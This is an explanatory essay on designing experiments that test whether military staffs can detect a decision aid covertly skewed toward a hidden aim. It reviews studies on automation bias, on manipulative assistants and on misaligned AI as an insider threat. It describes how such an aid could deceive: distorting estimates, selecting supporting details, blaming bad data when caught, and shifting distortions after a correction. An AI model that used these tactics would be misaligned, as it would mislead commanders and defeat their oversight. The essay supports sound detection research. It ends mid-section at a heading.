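# Designing Command-and-Control Experiments with Skewed Decision Aids

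## What a command-and-control experiment is, and how a misaligned aid differs from a faulty one

A command-and-control experiment is a controlled study of how military commanders and their staffs make decisions. Participants work through a simulated task while researchers vary one condition, such as the time available or the software that advises them, and record what the participants decide. Many of these experiments concern decision aids, which are software that gives a commander or staff recommendations, rankings, estimates or a picture of the situation. Researchers have mostly asked whether people rely on such aids too much or too little. They need a different kind of experiment to find out whether people would notice an aid that steers them toward an aim of its own.

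### Command, staff and decision aids

The US Army defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reported this definition when the Army brought the term back into its manuals. Command belongs to one person, and the Australian Defence Force's doctrine manual *Command* (2024) holds that person accountable for whatever the unit does or fails to do. Control is the exchange of orders, reports and feedback that keeps the force doing what the commander decided.

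The staff handle most of that traffic. They gather and analyse information, recommend options, write plans and orders, and track how an operation is going. According to the manual, a competent commander could do much of this work alone, but very slowly.

Its main example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar reports went to a filter room, where staff reconciled conflicting ones. Operations staff then combined the result with observers' sightings and data on friendly aircraft, producing the picture used to decide which fighters to send where. Britain's advantage came from this organisation, since Germany had better radar equipment. But it also meant that the people sending up fighters depended on a picture others had made, so a mistake in the filter room could have affected every decision that followed.

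AI decision aids now do some of this work. An aid may propose courses of action, which are candidate plans setting out who moves where and when. It may also identify a target as friendly or hostile, summarise intelligence reports, or keep the map of everyone's positions up to date. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also list routing forces, allocating supplies and prioritising medical care. They report that twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using a US targeting aid called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. So small a team cannot recheck all of that work and has to trust much of what the aid produces.

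### How a typical experiment runs

The task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) is a good example of the standard design, although the study was about a gene. Each of 100 participants saw a map with three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. They had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to engage it, following fixed rules about distance. A recommendation such as "E2-A3" appeared beside the map. Participants could follow or overrule it, and they could click a button to see the relevant distances before deciding.

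Participants did 50 trials without the aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time, which meant 40 planted errors. The researchers told participants only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and recorded each choice, its speed and whether the participant had checked. With the imperfect aid, participants chose correctly on 88 to 90% of trials, compared with 82 to 84% unaided, but the aid hurt their performance on the trials where its recommendation was wrong.

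The design has changed little since. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had students choose between two uninhabited vehicles on 150 missions, with advice from a "Recommender" that was again 80% reliable. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor such as rain, miscalculated the factor's effect, or both. The researchers also put errors too small to change the recommendation into 10% of the trials with correct advice, so that participants would not reject advice as soon as they spotted an error. Kahn and colleagues instead had participants classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy before receiving advice, then keep or change their answer, so the researchers could see directly whether the advice changed anyone's answer.

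In the first two of these tasks, no outcome carried over from one trial to the next, so the effects of forty wrong recommendations could not accumulate. Parasuraman and colleagues put new positions on the map after every decision, and Tatasciore and colleagues labelled their vehicles 1 and 2 arbitrarily.

### Names for following and rejecting advice

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the aid raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite, where people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite as an example the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat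 system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

Most experiments sort each response into one of four cells. Different research traditions have given the cells different names.

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion, disuse, false alarm |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias, misuse, miss | Correct reject, hit |

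"Hit", "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells a signal from background noise. If an error in the advice is the signal, the two basic rates are:

- hit rate *H* = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations
- false alarm rate *F* = correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations

A participant who rejects 30 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 16 of the 160 correct ones in a 200-trial block has a hit rate (*H*) of 75% and a false alarm rate (*F*) of 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a participant who rejected everything would have a hit rate of 100% without detecting anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people oversee the advice, gives an example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false alarm rate. The two rates are usually combined into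 a measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first participant scores about 1.96, and someone who rejects good and bad advice equally often scores zero.

Studies define these labels differently, which makes their results easy to misread when compared. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above. Kahn and colleagues use "correct reject" for what the table counts as a hit. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses the textbook definition of a "correct rejection", which is judging noise to be noise. When errors are the signal, that means accepting good advice. For a study of aids that may be working against their users, it makes sense to treat the error as the signal and to print the definition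 next to the numbers.

### Honest, faulty, biased and skewed aids

In a hypothetical study, the staff of a brigade, an army formation of several thousand soldiers, must choose between a northern and a southern supply route in each of 12 sessions. An aid estimates travel times, bridge limits and enemy threat, and recommends a route.

An honest aid serves the stated mission and contains no planted errors. If the northern bridge can carry the trucks, the screen shows that it can. The advice may still turn out badly, because the enemy can move after the estimate is made.

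A faulty aid has planted errors that are independent of one another and have no common direction. For example, it overstates the northern bridge's limit in one session and the southern route's fuel needs in another.

A biased aid has one fixed technical defect that skews its errors in one direction. For example, its map lacks a new road in the north, so it overestimates every northern journey time by forty minutes. This favors the south each time, but not because of any aim.

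In a skewed aid, the distortions are chosen to serve a hidden aim, here to get the supplies onto the southern route. In one session, the aid slightly understates the northern bridge limit. In another, it puts an old report of an ambush in the north at the top of the summary. When the southern route would be chosen anyway, the aid distorts nothing.

The last two aids both lean south, and over a few sessions a staff could easily mistake one for the other. They behave differently after a correction. Correcting the map makes the biased aid as good as an honest one, but if somebody corrects the bridge limit, the skewed aid will distort some other estimate.

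The skewed aid is an experimental stand-in for misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Such a system can arise without anyone intending it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a program to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the program still went to the right-hand end instead of to the coin.

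CNAS draws three contrasts between misalignment and plain unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable improves its results, but a more capable targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets is only better at finding them. Misalignment can also go unnoticed in testing because the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour, as it did with the coin. Finally, a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. An imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some effort, while a misaligned one keeps pursuing the same wrong goal and may resist correction. The coin experiment supports the second contrast well. The third is more of an argument than a finding, but it matters most to an experimenter because errors cannot compound in separate ten-second trials.

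One reason to study this now is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which, as CNAS points out, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military settings, because war produces situations unlike anything in training and opponents try to disrupt the software, but it notes that little research has examined whether a military context changes a model's behaviour. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), calls AI scheming a new kind of insider threat. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues develop that idea in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They report that AI models now run on classified US military networks and that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform,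 has passed 1.3 million users. They define an insider as anyone or anything with authorised access that does damage, intentionally or not, yet most government programmes against insiders cover only people. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a strong claim given that the evidence comes mainly from contrived tests, and they caution that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to deployment.

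### Rejecting bad advice and inferring a hidden aim

Suppose the brigade staff turn down one bad recommendation to go south, and the experimenter scores a hit. That hit alone is weak evidence that the staff have begun to recognize that the aid is misaligned, because they may have preferred the north from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own data, where a participant who sticks with a first answer may distrust the aid or may just be confident.

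*Beyond Accuracy* offers a partial remedy, which is to record whether an overseer who rejects an error also names what was actually wrong (a "right-reason hit"). In the brigade, this would separate an officer who says the bridge figure is too low from one who rejects the advice out of general wariness. But faulty and biased aids also produce errors, so spotting the wrong figure doesn't show that the officer has recognized the aid as misaligned. For aim inference, the officer must also correctly conclude that the aid serves a hidden aim and say what that aim is.

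If a faulty aid's errors are independent and favour each route equally often, a single error in favour of the south has a probability of one half, so it is weak evidence of a skew. Six in a row have a probability of 1 in 64, so independent faults look like a poor explanation. The missing road on the map still explains all six, however. Before concluding that something is steering them south, the staff would have to notice that the errors come from different places and appear when the choice is close.

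A skewed aid may also give no bad recommendation for the officer to reject. It can work through correlated distortions, which are small changes to many outputs that each look acceptable but together favour one outcome. If both routes are defensible on the day, no rule the experimenter could write in advance would mark recommending the south as an error, so there would be no hits to score. Conversely, an officer who has worked out the aid's aim may still follow its advice in a session where the southern route really is better.

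Experiments with civilians suggest that people can use a system with a hidden objective and still be satisfied with it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people a chat assistant for financial or emotional decisions. Some of the assistants had hidden instructions to push harmful options. In the financial scenarios, 98% of people with the neutral assistant found it helpful, compared with 87% of those with the basic manipulative assistant and 79% of those whose manipulative assistant also had a set of psychological tactics. Only 13% and 29% of the two manipulated groups mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but nobody had asked them about motives, so some may have had doubts they didn't write down.

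In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had all 488 participants talk to an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. About half also saw on-screen warnings that named the assistant's tactics and incentives, and this group shifted their beliefs toward the objective 78% less. Before revealing the objective, the researchers asked everyone to say in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, a question they reserved for exploratory analysis. This is the right question for studying aim inference, but only the group without warnings could show whether people work out the answer unaided, because the other group had been reading about the assistant's incentives since its third reply.

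## What officers have been tested on so far

The participants in both of those experiments were civilians. Far fewer researchers have tested decision aids with military personnel, and none in the four bodies of work closest to this subject gave the aid a hidden aim. They measured how cadets treat wrong advice, whether soldiers mind that a recommendation comes from a machine, how good machine-made plans are, and how officers react when someone attacks the equipment they are operating.

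### Wrong advice about aircraft

The most direct test of whether future officers follow wrong advice is the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues gave to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 a course director emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit for taking the survey. The 236 who completed it took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 people from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

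Participants practised on five aircraft and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each. In eight of the nine conditions, they then saw a message with an identification attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then change their answer. The researchers randomised the source, the description and whether the advice was right, so the advice was wrong about half the time regardless of how the source was described.

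The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
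| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. The totals of 516 and 1,592 seem to include every easier round with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. The model estimates, which cover only rounds with wrong advice, are about twice as high.

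The 44.4% is harder to interpret. It probably doesn't mean that cadets turned down good advice nearly half the time, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. If about half of the 516 rounds carried right advice, the 229 rejections would make up nearly nine in ten of those rounds. But cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so in most of these rounds they had presumably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but much of what they counted as aversion may have been agreement. The same rule could also make participants look better at rejecting bad advice than they were, because a cadet who first gave the wrong answer and then received wrong advice confirming it would count as having rejected that advice. A later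 study could avoid both problems by calculating the rates only on rounds where the advice contradicts the first answer.

The gap between cadets and the public looks better supported, although some of it might come from differences in skill. The public averaged 52% in practice, where guessing would get 50%, and people who are guessing have little reason to refuse advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys, but Kahn and colleagues think this matters little because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI.

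There is another problem with treating the cadets' reluctance to switch as good judgment. On a choice between two answers, advice that is right half the time is worthless, so a participant who ignored all of it would have done as well as anyone could by listening. Cadets did pay some attention to it, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting tested sources more would be sensible in a real headquarters, but in the experiment the description of the source was unrelated to its accuracy. A misaligned aid that behaves well in testing would also be truthfully described as extensively tested.

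After the ten rounds, participants answered general questions about AI. Cadets worried more than the public about its dangers but were much less inclined to call it sinister. Among cadets, those who disagreed with "sinister" outnumbered those who agreed by 32.8 percentage points, while slightly more of the public agreed than disagreed. This was the closest survey question to one about intent, and it concerned AI in general rather than the adviser on the screen. Still, people with these attitudes may well suspect a fault first when an aid goes wrong.

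The wrong identifications weren't skewed in one direction either, because the advice was wrong at random. The results therefore don't show whether the cadets would have noticed a skewed aid, such as one that misidentified aircraft only as enemies, and only when the picture was poor. The cadets also worked alone and were not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, and using team experiments to test the effect of orders to trust an algorithm.

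### Strike recommendations from a person or a machine

Cadets changed their answers about as often for the human analyst (6.1%) as for the algorithm (6.5%), but the source of the advice did matter to Israeli personnel deciding whether to approve strikes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of an AI military targeting aid, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The experiments tested the widespread fear of automation bias and instead showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

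Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar and one of the investigators, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky complains that writers on law and ethics often assume without evidence that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

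The stakes may explain why the Israeli personnel distinguished between human and machine when the cadets did not. The cadets only had to label an aircraft, while the Israeli personnel had to accept responsibility for a strike and its harm to people nearby. Shereshevsky cites earlier research in which people were often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks were high.

Automation bias also has a different meaning here. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* set out to test whether personnel would defer more to AI-generated intelligence than to human analysts. They didn't, but they could still have deferred too much to both, and comparing approval rates can't rule that out. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to know which targets were sound and check whether participants approved the unsound ones.

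For anyone worried about hidden aims, the effect of extra detail matters more than the aversion. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users something of what lies behind a recommendation, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation and reduced aversion. That clearly helps when the aid is honest, but a skewed aid could choose which details to show, as with the old ambush report in the brigade study. An experimenter could test this by giving one group honest supporting details and another group details selected to favour the south.

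A general aversion to machines wouldn't be much protection. A staff that discounts everything the aid recommends will be misled less often, but it will also turn down good advice.

### Machine-made plans in the Air Force

Staffs have to produce plans as well as accept or reject single items, such as an aircraft identification or a proposed strike. The US Air Force has been testing AI tools for planning in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes the first event, which brought software developers together with US and Canadian personnel in April 2025. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that the series was still running in July 2026,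 when teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans quickly.

The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Seven development teams watched crews work without software, built tools for them, and then compared unaided crews with crews using the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools responded in under ten seconds and were as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

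No crew can read 6,000 solutions in an hour, so something has to shorten the list. If software does it, a skewed aid could steer its users just by how it ranks the options, even if every option it displays is sound.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the sprints, gave a more sober account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. His example was a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. A planner who knows the weapon can catch that mistake by checking a single plan against the forecast.

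The errors could also share a cause. According to the Department of War, a single adjustment to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One flaw therefore accounted for over two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. If that flaw favoured one type of weapon, the tool was an unintentionally biased aid.

The best-known figures come from the third sprint, in September 2025, which also included British personnel. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the tools generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

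That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained why in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The 97% came from one company, which had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written material for its software in advance. The personnel received the same background, about 20 pages, but had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. The problems they were given fell outside their normal training, and they used unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating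 courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The organisers also couldn't fully simulate weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The third sprint may therefore have been a poor test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

Trust in the tools rose as the sprint went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical at first, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased the lieutenant's trust. That response is reasonable when planners can see and fill a tool's gaps, but with a skewed aid the staff might correct the obvious 20% and accept the part that contained the distortion. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that the more coherent output of better models can hide a weak assumption from an officer who didn't build the plan.

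A viability score can't reveal a skew, because each plan is scored separately. If both of the brigade's routes were viable in every session, an aid that always recommended the southern one would score 100%. To see the pattern, an experimenter would have to record which viable plan the aid put first in each session, and DASH's published results don't include that.

### Cyber-attacks on an unmanned vehicle

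An earlier Air Force experiment did involve hostile intent, and it is the closest precedent for a study of skewed aids, although the officers weren't choosing between plans. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight mission scenarios, some of which included a cyber-attack on the vehicle. An automated detector called Sentinel was meant to warn of attacks, but it sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm. Slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2018) describe a remote-controlled truck and scenarios that ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East.

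In false-alarm scenarios, where officers received an alert but there was no attack, the researchers rated 95.3% of responses as highly desirable, and the alert did not make officers more suspicious. In a dissertation on the same line of research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay proposes that an alert makes operators look for more information, and that this search may lead to suspicion. Presumably, officers who looked into a false alarm found nothing wrong and carried on.

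The officers did much worse when Sentinel missed an attack. They became more suspicious even without an alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond, but then reached very different decisions. The researchers rated 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and classed 21.9% as over-reliance. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses per type of scenario, or two from each officer. That would mean 11 less desirable responses and 14 cases of over-reliance, compared with 61 highly desirable responses to false alarms. The difference is large, but the group of officers was small.

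Relying too much on a detector when it gives no alert is an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure such errors because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A skewed aid could exploit this over-reliance by omitting a warning about the southern route, leaving the staff no false statement to catch.

The officers grew suspicious without an alert, which is encouraging, but they had two advantages that a brigade staff would lack. An attack that interferes with a vehicle can show in how the vehicle behaves, whereas a bridge limit that is slightly too low looks like any other number. Sentinel's presence also reminded the officers that somebody might attack, and planning software includes no such reminder.

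Gay and colleagues also found that more suspicious officers performed worse, but the performance measure included response time, so officers could score lower because they stopped to check. Gay also raises the possibility in the dissertation that suspicion may be related to performance through the time taken. A study of skewed aids should report decision speed and quality separately, because a combined score could penalise the officers who are closest to working out that the aid is skewed.

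The SERC slides list perceived malicious intent among the measures, in line with a theory that treats it as a critical component of suspicion. These officers therefore gave their views on whether an outside attacker meant harm. Sentinel's failures, however, were ordinary misses and false alarms, and no scenario required an officer to consider that Sentinel might be deliberately withholding an alert.

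A later University of Virginia project, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), moved the attacks to an unmanned aircraft and recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology. After each mission, the pilots recorded in an online survey how confident they were and how they had chosen between ways of recovering the aircraft, some better and some quicker. This kind of record would be useful for studying hidden aims, because it can show that someone made the right choice for the wrong reason. Such a study would also need a question about what the attacker was trying to achieve.

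### The studies side by side

In this table, errors are correlated if they favour one outcome across many decisions.

| Study | Were errors correlated? | Was there a hidden aim? | How many sessions? | Did researchers ask about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | No, the researchers randomised whether advice was right | No | One, with ten identifications | Only whether AI in general is sinister |
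| *Black Box Warfare* | No planted pattern reported | None reported | Two experiments, with no repeated sessions reported | No question reported |
| DASH, 2025 | Not by design, though one flaw caused most of one tool's errors | None planted | Three two-week sprints, each with a different task | No question reported |
| Gay and colleagues | No common direction reported in Sentinel's misses and false alarms | Not in Sentinel; the hostile intent was an outside attacker's | Eight scenarios | Yes, about malicious intent behind the attacks |

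## Choosing the aids to compare

If a study gives some staffs an honest aid and others a skewed one, comparing how far each group trusted the advice won't show whether officers recognised a hidden aim. The skewed aid also gives worse advice, and officers who noticed only that would trust it less too.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered science and logic questions, discussed a few of them with a language model, and could then change their answers. In one experiment, participants rated a model that kept arguing for wrong answers as more deceptive than one that argued for right answers, even when nobody had told them which answers were right. Participants who did learn the right answers rated the unhelpful model as more incorrect, more mistaken and more deceptive, so "deceptive"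 may have meant little more than "wrong", and the ratings may not show that participants sensed a hostile adviser. Participants were also unsure whether the false claims came from malicious instructions or honest error. The researchers had instructed the model to give all of its wrong answers, so they had no group with honest errors for comparison.

The manipulation experiment by Sabour and colleagues has the same gap. In its emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the basic manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. An assistant that recommended the same options out of incompetence might have led people to switch just as often.

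### Four aids for the brigade

The remedy is to add aids that are wrong just as often, but for other reasons. In the full version of the brigade study, each staff makes 96 choices between the northern and southern routes, eight in each of 12 sessions. Both routes take about six hours and the better one is at most 30 minutes faster, so the choices are close, but the researchers know the right answer each time. The hidden aim is now to send supplies north, not south as in the earlier sketch.

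The researchers assign each staff at random to one of four groups, or arms, and each arm uses a different aid.

| Aid | Recommends north | Wrong recommendations | Direction of the errors | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 48 of 96 (50%) | 0 | None | None |
| Faulty | About 48 (50%) | 19 | Either way, at random | Several estimates |
| Biased | 67 (70%) | 19 | All north | Southern travel times |
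| Skewed | 67 (70%) | 19 | All north | Whichever estimate serves the aim |

The skewed aid gives the same recommendations as the honest aid, except that it changes 40% of the southern ones (about 19 of 48) to northern ones, which brings the northern total to 67. It is still right 80% of the time, the same reliability that Parasuraman and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues gave their imperfect aids.

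The biased aid reaches the same total by adding 12 minutes to every southern travel time. Suppose that, in the 48 choices where the south is better, its advantage is spread evenly from 0 to 30 minutes. The extra 12 minutes then reverses the 40% of those choices where the advantage is less than 12 minutes.

The faulty arm has a precedent in a betting game. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, paired 16 players with 16 advisers who knew more about each outcome and sometimes earned a bonus by misleading the player. In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew each recommendation from a deck that was right either 80% or 20% of the time. The advice was still unreliable, but players knew there was no intention behind it, whereas the brigade staffs will have to work out whether there is one. *Test-retest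 reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* describes a later version that is closer to the staffs' position, because the researchers told participants that wrong advice could come from mistakes or from the adviser's own incentives.

The nearest precedents for the biased arm are medical. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Their unaided decisions showed no bias, but with recommendations from a biased algorithm, both groups chose the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. An unintended defect can therefore steer experts' decisions, and a staff that notices this still has to find the cause.

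### Matching the errors

The comparisons work only if the three imperfect aids match in every respect except the one under study, so equal accuracy isn't enough. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme, with help from AI answers that were 70% accurate in every condition. Participants could accept a theme that wasn't there or reject one that was, and a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. The faulty and skewed aids in the brigade study are also equally accurate, but the skewed aid's errors all favour the north and serve a hidden aim.

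The aids' errors also need to do equal harm and come at the same time. Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a search game around this requirement. A person and a robot look for targets, and in some rounds the robot picks one that loses the team 100 points. In one condition nobody gains from this, while in the other the robot adds 100 points to its own score. The team loses the same amount in the same rounds in both conditions. Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, added a robot that always helps the team, which gives three of the four arms. However, the game shows players which targets the robot collected, so they can tell its motive, whereas the brigade staffs get no such information.

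In the brigade study, the biased aid goes wrong only where the south is less than 12 minutes better, and its errors lose six minutes on average. If the skewed aid's errors fell anywhere among the 48 southern choices, they would lose 15 minutes on average, and officers might catch them more often simply because they were bigger. To match the average time lost per error, the skewed aid should go wrong on the same 19 choices as the biased one.

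For the faulty aid, the researchers can pair each of those 19 choices with another in the same session where the north is better by the same number of minutes. A coin toss then decides which choice in each pair the aid gets wrong. This produces 19 errors in independent directions, with the same delays and timing as in the other arms. The delays total about 114 minutes if a staff follows all the errors. About one set of tosses in 16 would still put 14 or more of the errors on the same side, so each staff should get its own set.

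The visibility of the errors is harder to match. Officers would notice at once if an aid gave a bridge limit of 4 tonnes instead of 40, but they might miss a slightly pessimistic threat estimate. One solution is to show each planted error to officers outside the study, give them the source data and a few minutes to check it, and keep only the errors that similar proportions of them catch.

Even then the match won't be exact. The biased aid displays a wrong southern travel time in all 96 choices, although the error changes only 19 recommendations. An officer who checks that figure at any point can find the error, whereas most checks on the skewed aid will find nothing wrong. The researchers should log which figures officers look up, to see whether the biased aid seemed less harmful only because its error was easier to find.

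### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the honest and faulty arms shows the effect of bad advice alone. The faulty and biased arms have equally bad advice, so the difference between them comes from the biased aid's errors sharing a direction and a single cause. The biased and skewed arms give identical recommendations and differ only in whether a fixed defect or a hidden aim produced them. The faulty and skewed arms differ in both direction and aim, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference in results.

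In an invented example, researchers ask every staff whether the aid is working toward an outcome of its own. The share that says it is deliberately pushing them north is 2% in the honest arm, 10% in the faulty arm, 30% in the biased arm and 45% in the skewed arm. Researchers who compared only the honest and skewed aids would report that the hidden aim raised the share by 43 percentage points. With all four arms, they can attribute 8 of those points to bad advice and 20 to the errors' common direction and cause. Only the remaining 15 reflect anything particular to the hidden aim. The 30% in the biased arm is also a false alarm rate, because the biased aid had no hidden aim.

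People do respond to the reason behind a failure when they know it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military missions with a robot or human guide. On each mission an explosive went off just ahead of them. The guide attributed one explosion to a weak sensor and the other to having chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Average ratings of the guide's benevolence on a five-point scale rose from 3.1 to 3.8 after the sensor explanation and fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the other.

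The guide gave the students the reason, so they didn't have to infer it. A skewed aid could exploit this by blaming bad data for each error that officers caught, and the results suggest that the excuse would restore much of their trust.

### Entering the travel times by hand

The biased and skewed aids give the same recommendations but respond differently to a correction, so the study should let officers replace an estimate. At the start of session 7, a patrol that has driven the southern route reports its actual travel times, and from then on the staff enter these times by hand.

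With its errors gone, the biased aid recommends north in about 24 of the remaining 48 choices. The skewed aid begins to distort another estimate, perhaps the threat in the south, and recommends north about 34 times. The faulty aid loses only the errors that came from southern travel times, and its other errors continue in both directions. To identify the skewed aid, officers should look for errors that persist and keep favoring north.

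The reasoning behind this test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as any valve, but it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider. The biased aid is like the rock because it favours the north only while the wrong travel time happens to have that effect.

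Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. The skewed aid may be similar. If the red team, which designs the aid, has written its fallback distortions in advance, the adaptation belongs partly to the team, although officers see the same change in the advice either way.

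Every staff in every arm should enter the new times in the same session. If the officers chose when to do it, the most suspicious ones would do it first, and the results would depend on who ran the test as well as which aid they had.

The test can also mislead. A biased aid with a second defect would keep favouring the north after the correction and so look skewed, which is why the study's biased aid has only one defect. Conversely, a skewed aid could stop distorting anything for a few sessions after a correction and look like a biased aid that somebody had repaired. The researchers have to decide beforehand whether to allow this, because it makes the officers' task much harder.

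### Whether the cause matters

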